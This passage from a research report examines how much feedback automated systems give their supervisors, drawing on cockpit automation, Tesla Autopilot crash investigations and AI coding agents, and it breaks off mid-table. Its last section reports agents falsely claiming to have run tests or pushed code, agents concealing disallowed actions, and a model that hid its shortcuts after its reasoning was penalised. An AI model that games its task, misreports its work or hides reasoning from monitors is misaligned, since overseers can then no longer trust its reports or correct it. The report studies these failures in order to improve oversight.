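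Operators may also choose badly when to ask for more detail. They can tell when a task looks hard but often cannot tell when the automation is wrong, and automation can make mistakes on easy tasks. The captain of the China Airlines 747 would probably not have asked his autopilot for any more detail, because the aircraft looked level.

### Enough to steer a robot

An operator who shares control with a machine has even less time to read. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people move objects with a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

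*movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's input*

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the robot's confidence in its guess, whether or not the guess is right. At an α of 0.2, the person mostly controls the arm. At 0.8, the robot mostly controls it, and if it has guessed wrong, the person has to push hard against it.

Participants worked without feedback and with four kinds of it. A simple visual display drew a box around the object the robot had chosen, and a detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates with a confidence score for each. A simple voice named the robot's choice whenever it changed, and a detailed voice also gave confidence scores for the more likely candidates.

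All four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the person's goal more of the time and change less often. The better match makes it unlikely that the robot was just keeping wrong guesses for longer. The four did not differ significantly, so the main benefit came from showing the robot's current guess. With 25 participants, the experiment could still have missed a modest benefit from the extra detail.

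How much detail people preferred depended on the task. When they shelved groceries, 52% preferred the detailed visual display and 24% the simple one. When they sorted recycling from a cluttered table, 16% preferred the detailed display and 48% the simple one. Only the simple display significantly raised trust, and only in the sorting task. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but did not look at them while sorting.

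The sorting task was the more ambiguous of the two, which might be expected to make people want more information about the robot's uncertainty, but they were also busier during it. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle describes this difficulty, in which people need more information just when they have less time to take it in.

### Why alarms fail as feedback

When faults are rare, most alerts from even an excellent alarm are false. Alarms therefore don't avoid the problem of how much information to give the operator, even though the operator can ignore them until they sound.

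Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 checks. An alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds by mistake in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a million checks:

- There are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 checks with no fault, and the alarm sounds in 9,999 of them.
- The alarm therefore sounds 10,098 times, and 99 of those alarms are real.

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *h* is the share of faults that the alarm catches and *f* is the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

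*hp / (hp + f(1 − p))*

| Faults | Caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 2 |

Catching every fault barely changes the result, because nearly all the alarms are false. The last row shows that the same alarm works reasonably well on a machine that often fails. Making automation more reliable therefore makes its alarms less believable, unless the false alarm rate falls as fast as the failure rate.

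An operator who ignored every alarm in the first row would be right 99% of the time. If each alarm took one minute to investigate, the operator would spend about 102 minutes to find each real fault. Operators with other work to do will soon stop investigating or switch the alarm off.

Raising the alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the alarm miss more faults. On d′, the signal detection measure used in the laboratory experiments, this alarm scores about 4.65, far higher than any participant in those experiments. If the designer raised the threshold until the false alarm rate was 0.01%, the alarm would catch only about 82 of the 100 faults, and more than half of its alarms would still be false.

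Woods and Sarter add that designers often set alarm thresholds that trigger too early or too late. An alarm may also sound while the crew is dealing with something more serious, and their first reaction may be to silence it. An alarm usually indicates only that a value has crossed a threshold. The Lion Air crew had several warnings at once, but none indicated what was moving the stabiliser.

### Showing changes, the near future and patterns

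Woods and Sarter instead proposed a display that operators can check at a glance. It should mark changes, show what comes next and make abnormal patterns stand out, which are the three criteria they set for cockpit displays.

A fuel display could meet all three criteria. It could draw the three tanks side by side instead of listing their levels as numbers, mark the level each should have reached by now, and extend a line to the level each will reach in half an hour. The fuel in a leaking tank would drop below its mark, and the crew would see this before the numbers looked alarming. Such a display would probably have made the fuel leak Norman describes obvious.

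Woods and Sarter's main evidence was the contrast between the moving map and the mode labels. They doubted small improvements to the labels would help much, and thought telling pilots to watch the labels more closely or call out changes was generally ineffective. They admitted that an equally good display for climbs and descents would be much harder to design, since it has to show height and time as well as position.

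This advice is sensible, but it comes from watching pilots, not from experiments that added one property at a time. Belsare and colleagues provide some experimental support for showing the near future, because a single box around the robot's target improved coordination. The outlier message in the apartment experiments supports drawing attention to abnormal patterns. In both cases, a little well-chosen information worked at least as well as a fuller account of the machine's reasoning.

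The designer of a pattern display has to know what normal looks like, and a fault that nobody anticipated may not change the pattern. These displays are therefore best at revealing departures from a well-understood process, such as fuel use.

### Warnings that grow in stages

Woods and Sarter wanted automation to give staged warnings as it nears its limits, which requires the designer to decide when each stage should start and how much information it should give. A machine can also be having difficulty without having failed, as when an autopilot is compensating for turbulence, and the warning has to distinguish this from normal operation.

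The earlier example of an autopilot that can correct up to 10 units of imbalance shows how stages could work. A fixed report at 4 units gave a crew that needed five minutes only three minutes' warning of a fast fault. The later stages could instead depend on the time remaining, which is

*(limit − current correction) / rate of growth*

| Stage | Starts when | Fault growing by 0.5 units a minute | Fault growing by 2 units a minute |
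|---|---|---|---|
| quiet mark on the display | the correction reaches 4 units | minute 8 | minute 2 |
| caution showing the time left | 5 minutes remain | minute 15 | immediately |
| warning to prepare to take over | 2 minutes remain | minute 18 | minute 3 |

The crew now gets at least five minutes' notice of either fault, plus an early hint of the slow one. In practice the autopilot would need a little time to measure the rate, and a gust of wind could briefly look like a fast fault. Averaging over a longer period would prevent some false cautions but delay the real ones.

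Giving alarms in stages can also make them more believable. Suppose the alarm in the earlier calculation produces only a quiet mark, and a louder warning sounds if a second, independent check with the same accuracy agrees. The second check would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the loud warnings would be real, compared with 1 in 102 of the original alarms, and the operator would miss only one more fault in a million checks.

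Checking one source against another works only if the two fail for different reasons. On the *Royal Majesty*, the alarm compared two positions that came from the same instruments, so the positions agreed even though both were wrong.

The evidence for staged warnings is encouraging but limited. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with a middle level helped people who were also doing another task. US aircraft rules divide alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories according to how quickly the crew must respond. But these levels mostly rank different problems by urgency, whereas Woods and Sarter wanted a single problem to become more noticeable as it grew.

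### Detail on request, and explanation at other times

Several researchers recommend keeping the main display simple and letting people ask for more. Kulesza and colleagues suggested starting with a concrete reason for a particular decision and explaining how the system works in general only if the user asks. In their experiment, people seldom consulted the overview of the recommender, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other type of explanation. Goldstein and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks, but they had not tested this.

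The best direct test is the adaptable display, which neither improved accuracy nor measurably reduced it, so showing detail on request is a reasonable way to keep a display uncluttered. It is a poor way to reveal a hidden fault, because the operator must first suspect one, so the information that would prompt a question has to be visible from the start.

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, has proposed moving much of the explanation to before and after the job. If an operator had to follow everything a machine was doing and why, the machine would save the operator little work. Miller points out that human teams agree on a plan and train together before a job and review it afterward, so they need to say little during it.

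An operator and a machine could do the same. During planning, they could agree on the goal, the methods the machine may use and when it should ask for help. Training would show the operator how the machine behaves in unusual situations. A review afterwards would explain any surprises and correct the operator's mental model before the next job. During the work itself, the machine would mainly need to report departures from what they had agreed.

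This fits well with the evidence on understanding. The participants who learned most from detailed explanations had time to study them, whereas most people sorting recycling with a robot preferred feedback without confidence scores. It would also address some of the gaps in knowledge that Sarter and Woods found among airline pilots, such as not knowing how to leave approach mode. A pilot on final descent has no time to learn that from a display.

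The argument rests mainly on the comparison with human teams, though, and it has two practical difficulties. People forget their training, especially for situations they rarely face, and a plan covers only what somebody anticipated. Learning about MCAS beforehand would have helped the Lion Air crew, but they would still have needed to recognise during the flight that it was active.

### What the law counts as enough

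Regulators have to decide whether a design gives people enough information before anyone knows which failures will occur. The US rule for the cockpits of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302, does this by starting from the crew's tasks. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended function. The rule requires:

- the controls and information needed for those tasks, in a clear form and with suitable precision
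- access to them that suits how urgent, frequent and long the tasks are
- awareness of the effects of the crew's own actions, where safety depends on it
- equipment whose behaviour is "predictable and unambiguous" in ways that matter to the crew, and that lets them intervene
- ways to manage the errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make, as far as practicable

This is close to observability, and it also covers directability. Like the smallest adequate display in the formal analysis, it does not require showing pilots all the internal logic. But it has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to list the tasks. Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out of the crew manual implied that the crew had no separate task of supervising it and so needed no information about it.

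The rule also does not specify how many pilots must notice a mode change for a design to pass, how quickly they must notice it, or how busy they should be during the test. The manufacturer and the regulator have to settle these questions for each design.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The Act's high-risk category includes some systems used in medicine, hiring and education. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.

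Article 14 requires the system to have an interface that lets people oversee it effectively, and the oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Tying oversight to autonomy puts a version of Woods and Sarter's claim into law, but Article 14 requires more *oversight* as autonomy rises and doesn't specify how much of that should come from better feedback.

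The two articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU legislation, so the articles do not apply to them directly.

"Sufficiently" and "effectively" leave much to judgement. A provider could meet Article 13 with thorough instructions that an overseer read months ago or with a display that makes errors stand out, and the experiments suggest the results would be very different. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough. Reminding people to check the Recommender's advice carefully did not make them more accurate. Technical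 standards should eventually add some detail, and the most useful ones would require providers to plant errors in a realistic trial and report how many the overseers caught.

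## Partly automated cars: surveys, crash records and recalls

Millions of drivers now supervise automation without any training. A partly automated car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver must watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle a situation. Airlines teach pilots at least the basic modes of an autopilot, but a car owner may learn how the system works only by using it. The owner's mental model therefore depends heavily on the car's displays, behaviour and marketing.

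### What drivers think their cars can do

A system's name can affect what people expect of it. For *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked more than 2,000 drivers about five system names without naming the manufacturers. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Of these three, only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

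These drivers were reacting to a name, but regular users also overestimate their systems. IIHS surveyed about 600 owners, roughly 200 per system, for *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

| System | Hands on the wheel | If the driver steers | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | not needed for long periods | lane centring pauses | 53% |
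| Autopilot (Tesla) | needed | lane centring switches off | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan/Infiniti) | needed | lane centring stays on | 12% |

With 200 people in each group, the gap between Nissan's system and the other two is hard to explain by chance. The cause is unclear from the survey because the systems differed in design and marketing, and their owners differed in age and sex. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to choose a Tesla or a Cadillac.

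IIHS later examined drivers' mental models of manual steering in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). In the study, 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles watched a driver steer gently from one side of a lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping to steer when this happens, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop. Most owners in every group thought their system stayed on.

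Many Tesla and General Motors owners were therefore wrong about something that affects who is steering. This is an error state in the formal analysis, because the driver thinks lane centring is active when it is not. A General Motors system can reactivate by itself after the driver recentres the car and stops steering, but a Tesla driver has to switch lane centring back on.

The owners also watched videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. When the pickup was weaving, owners of systems that allow shared steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free. IIHS suggests that drivers intervene less if they have to reactivate the system each time. If so, this is a problem of directability, and correcting drivers' beliefs would not be enough to solve it.

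The 48% is a relative difference, which could mean a fall from 50% of drivers to 26%, or from 10% to about 5%. It also reflects only what people said they would do after watching a video that pointed out the hazard, whereas a driver on an empty motorway may not be looking when the pickup starts to weave.

### Workload, gaze and distraction

Experiments that observe drivers avoid this problem. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) that compared manual driving with partial automation, with 1,482 participants in total. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more of the behaviour with automation.

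| Measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| doing other tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| doing other tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| doing other tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The strongest of these results is that drivers look away more, and the evidence for it showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish significant findings more often than others. The evidence about other tasks, such as texting, is much weaker because it showed signs of that bias and the overall effect comes mainly from three simulator samples. People may feel freer to pick up a phone in a simulator, where they cannot crash, although the road studies could also have missed a small effect.

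Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver would look to check what the car is doing. Vasta and Biondi counted these separately and found that drivers with automation still looked more at other places away from the road, by 0.40 standard deviations. But more feedback on the panel may also draw drivers' eyes from the road, so where feedback appears matters as well as how much.

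The lack of a difference in workload is harder to interpret. Supervising a car may take as much effort as driving it, or bored drivers may fill their spare capacity with something else. Vasta and Biondi favour the second explanation for why drivers look away. Drivers reacted slightly more slowly to a signal with automation, which usually indicates more workload but can also happen when a driver has mentally disengaged.

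In a road study by Naujoks and colleagues, automation made no overall difference to how often drivers did other things while driving, but drivers who were used to it did them more often. A short experiment with new users could therefore underestimate how distracted owners become.

### What investigators found in Autopilot crashes

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusts the speed to the traffic.

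NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It had examined 956 crashes and set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The other 467 fell into three groups, and the drivers in each needed different information:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. The driver needed to be watching the road, and to know that the car was not going to stop.
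- In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road. The driver needed to know that nothing was steering.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. The driver needed to know that the conditions were unsuitable for Autopilot.

The second group of crashes involves the error that IIHS later found in its survey. Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control running, so the car holds its speed while drifting out of the lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 of these crashes, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. A driver who discovers the change from the car's movement has very little time to correct it.

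All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the first group, and they killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. In 135 incidents with data on drivers' responses, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, so the checks were a poor measure of whether anyone was supervising the car. NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks with unusually wide freedom to operate, and that this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The combination encouraged overtrust.

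Better feedback about the car would probably help most with accidental cancellation, because the driver cannot see from the road which systems are on. It would help less when a distracted driver has not noticed a fire engine that has been in plain view for ten seconds. That driver needs a prompt to look up, and a car that has failed to detect the fire engine cannot give a specific warning about it.

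### The recall

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 by sending them new software. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla acknowledged that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and that drivers might not recognise when Autosteer was cancelled. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. It maintained that the driver is responsible for the car at all times.

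Depending on the car's hardware, the update:

- made visual alerts more prominent
- made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off
- added checks on the driver when switching Autosteer on, using it off controlled-access highways and approaching traffic lights or signs
- suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall remedy was enough, after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

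In its own tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This finding applies to only one condition, but in that condition the car has less information about whether the driver is looking at the road. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought NHTSA's letter to Tesla showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems.

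Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, doubts that driver monitoring can solve these problems. A driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head", she told Fortune (2024). This is a fair objection to relying on cameras, though a camera can catch drivers who are looking at a phone.

### Why the recall is a poor test of feedback

The available numbers provide very little evidence about the recall's effect, even though the recall resembles a large experiment on adding feedback to automation. The table compares the crashes NHTSA analysed before and after the update.

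| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2023 | Cars with the update, to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Autosteer cancelled by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

The mix of crashes hardly changed. If the more prominent alerts had mainly prevented confusion about whether Autosteer was on, the share in the second row should have fallen. But 20 crashes are too few to rule out a substantial change, and an update that reduced all three types by the same proportion would not change the mix.

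Whether the crash rate fell after the recall depends on the baseline. NHTSA counted 251 of these crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, about 4.5 a month, and 216 over the following year, about 17 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall happened in about four and a half months, a rate about the same as in the first period and roughly a quarter of that in the second. Neither comparison shows whether the update worked, because the number of cars on the road and NHTSA's way of collecting reports both changed over these years.

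A proper comparison would need crashes per mile on Autopilot, on similar roads. Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to the police. The missing crashes make Autopilot look safer than it is. But most rival manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may look worse than they do simply because it learns of more crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), to check whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. Late reports could make a recent period look safer than it was.

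Even perfect crash data could not show which part of the update caused a fall in crashes, because the update changed too many things at once. A fall might have come from clearer alerts, from suspensions or from annoyed drivers using Autosteer less. Many of the new alerts concerned the driver's attention, not the state of the car. They are less like a display that reveals an error than like the reminders to check advice carefully in the vehicle-choosing experiment, which did not improve accuracy. More frequent reminders could also lose credibility, as other alarms do when they are usually unnecessary.

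Tesla could have run a much better test by sending the update to a random half of its cars first. At 17 relevant crashes a month across all its cars, the half without the update would have had about 34 in four months. If the update had halved the crash rate, the updated cars would have had about 17, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A second random split could have separated the effect of the clearer alerts from that of the suspensions.

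It is also uncertain whether partial automation makes driving safer. IIHS found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles gave no safety benefit beyond that of crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The finding concerns older systems, but it means that manufacturers cannot assume automation's benefits make up for the crashes that distracted drivers fail to prevent.

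### Where the matter stands in late 2026

Most of the recalled cars got the update quickly. NHTSA's completion figures for the first quarter of 2024 list 1,821,966 of them, about 90%, as remedied. There appears to be no published conclusion on whether the remedy was adequate. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire first response to the inquiry confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) confirms that no public version exists.

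Fatal crashes have continued. A Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri, killing its driver (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*). Another Tesla crossed a median and killed a man (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*). Tesla stated in its filings that driver assistance was engaged in both cases, but it redacted details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what either driver knew.

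NHTSA is now investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets but still needs supervision. When the agency began examining FSD crashes in poor visibility, it planned to consider the "adequacy of feedback or information the system provides to drivers", according to Automotive Report's *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million cars.

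Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

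These crashes show a limit to the claim that more capable automation needs more feedback. A more prominent warning would not have helped when the software had not detected that the cameras' view was impaired. Norman's proposed monitor, a second process that checks the first, would have the same problem if it relied on the same cameras. Nine crashes are not enough to establish how often this happens, and NHTSA thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

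### What the UN rule requires

US regulators mostly act after a defect appears. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve systems before sale. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers what it calls driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must clearly inform the driver:

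- whether the system is active or on standby
- when it detects a failure or a limit of what it can handle
- about manoeuvres such as lane changes
- when the driver needs to act, for example by looking at the road or holding the wheel.

The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away for more than about five seconds at normal driving speeds, the car must issue a warning and then make it more insistent. If the driver still does not respond, the car must make a controlled stop. Manufacturers may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do, which addresses the problem IIHS found with names.

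These requirements cover two of Wiener's three questions, what the machine is doing and what it will do next, but barely address the third, why it is doing it. That is probably reasonable for a driver with only seconds to react. A clear status display could have helped drivers who cancelled Autosteer without realising it, provided they noticed the change within a few seconds. The car must also report its limits, but it can report only those it detects, and in the FSD crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it often had not detected them.

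## AI agents that report on their own work

Unlike the autopilots and cars described so far, an AI agent can describe its work in ordinary sentences. An agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, leave it for an hour, and come back to a message that lists the files it changed and the tests it ran. Much of the evidence about supervising agents comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public programming interface.

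Language models can therefore supply the running commentary that Norman wanted from automation, but the model that does the work also writes the commentary, so the commentary can be wrong too.

### What a supervisor can see

| Record | What produces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| plan | the model, before or during the work | later changes of course |
| action log | the software that runs the model's tools | why the model took each action |
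| written reasoning | the model, as it works | any reasoning the model does without writing it down |
| permission request | the surrounding software, when the model tries to run a command | how the command fits into the rest of the task |
| final summary | the model, when it stops | most individual actions |

The action log is the best evidence of what happened, because the model does not write it. However, it is usually too long to read, so it makes data available without making the agent very observable. The plan and the summary are much easier to read, but a supervisor who relies on them is trusting the model's own account.

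### Plans that agents abandon

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, logs and final summaries from 5,851 sessions in which real developers used AI coding agents. The agents took 355,942 actions, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers used a language model to extract the steps from each plan and the claims from each summary. They then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into the same six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.

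| Measure | Result | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| share of actions that the summary mentioned | 9.4% | 5,115 |
| accuracy of a log rebuilt from the summary alone, from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 5,289 |
| share of planned steps that the agent abandoned | 27.7% | 2,646 |
| share of summaries that resembled the plan more than the log | 38.7% | 2,327 |

The 9.4% is low partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, so even an excellent summary of that length could cover only 7% of the actions. The accuracy score has a similar ceiling, because someone who correctly named four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score 0.13. A developer also doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened. These two figures show that a summary cannot replace the log, but they don't measure whether summaries leave out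 what matters.

Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan, so departing from a plan was not a sign of bad work. Agents, like people, often discover while reading the code that their plan no longer works. But supervisors may approve a plan, see a summary that resembles it, and wrongly assume that the agent followed it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether agents' summaries of their work drift back towards plans they abandoned. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. Instead, it reads two files and edits both without running the tests, then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests.

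| Record | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| plan | read, write, run |
| log | read, read, write, write |
| summary | write, run |

The agent's divergence from its plan is

*1 − (planned steps that appear in the log, in order) / (all planned steps) = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33*

and the drift of its summary is

*(share of the summary that fits the plan) − (share that fits the log) = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5*

A positive drift means the summary is closer to the plan than to what happened. The median was zero, so summaries were not generally closer to the plan. But drift rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and differences in record length did not explain this.

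Part of that correlation follows from how drift is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of the summary that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. Even then, the formulas don't force drift to be positive, so the correlation is still some evidence of real drift, though it probably overstates it.

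The most worrying examples come from 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. In one summary, an agent said that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent said that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed no such action. They found support in the log for only 36 of the 99 claims. The sample came from claims that simple rules could not match to an action, so this result does not mean that two-thirds of all claims are unsupported.

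A language model classified 66 of the same claims as supported, including 37 that the hand check had rejected. It rejected only 7 that the hand check had accepted. Because the model and the hand check agreed poorly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's classifications of the full set of claims.

They suggest that an interface should mark any claimed result that no action in the log could have verified. About a third of all claims concerned results, such as a fixed bug or a passed test. A mark beside "all tests pass" would show the developer that no tests had run, without making them read 59 actions. This would make the log more observable without adding any data.

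Agents have sometimes misreported their actions, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions attempts to cover up actions that were not allowed.

### Accurate reports that leave out a hazard

A report can be accurate and still omit what the supervisor most needs to know. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) attributes such omissions to the way people phrase a task. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, more dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. Shin then gave each description to four language models with three different instructions.

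| Instruction | Descriptions where the model reported the danger |
|---|---|
| report all significant findings | nearly 100% |
| provide a detailed work-up of the nodule | 8% to 53%, depending on the model |
| report only the nodule | 0% |

The last result shows only that the models followed instructions. The middle result is more serious, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to know about a collapsed lung. Current agents may do better, since some of these models, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026, and one of the seven models in the wider study kept reporting dangers regardless of its task.

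An agent with a narrow task may never make an unprompted remark like the one that exposed the fuel leak in Norman's example. In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin found that a second model with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. This suggests that operators should not rely entirely on the agent that does the task to report on it.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is the most direct answer agents give to Wiener's question of why the machine is doing something, and it can also reveal misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a second model can catch far more cheating if it reads the reasoning than if it sees only actions and outputs.

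This works only as long as the reasoning mentions the misbehaviour, and training can change that. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run that accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

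- Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If it took 126 by the end, it left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of shortcuts and probably concluded that the problem was shrinking. The equivalent in a cockpit would be disciplining first officers for mentioning problems.

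In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of language models at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving an autopilot more authority does not reduce the feedback its crew receives unless the designers remove some, but making a language model more capable may itself reduce feedback, which strengthens the case for adding other kinds.

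Supervisors often see little of an agent's reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 11.5% of the sessions they studied. The median length of that text was 40 characters, so it was probably a summary.

### Approving one command at a time

Permission requests let supervisors stop an action before it happens. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

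In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission requests in Claude Code with auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by reporting that users approved 97% of the requests. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request.

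A high approval rate is compatible with careful supervision. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests they look more closely at plans than at commands. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they catch errors.

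Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. The classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| tester refused | 137 | 6 |
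| tester approved | 800 | 110 |

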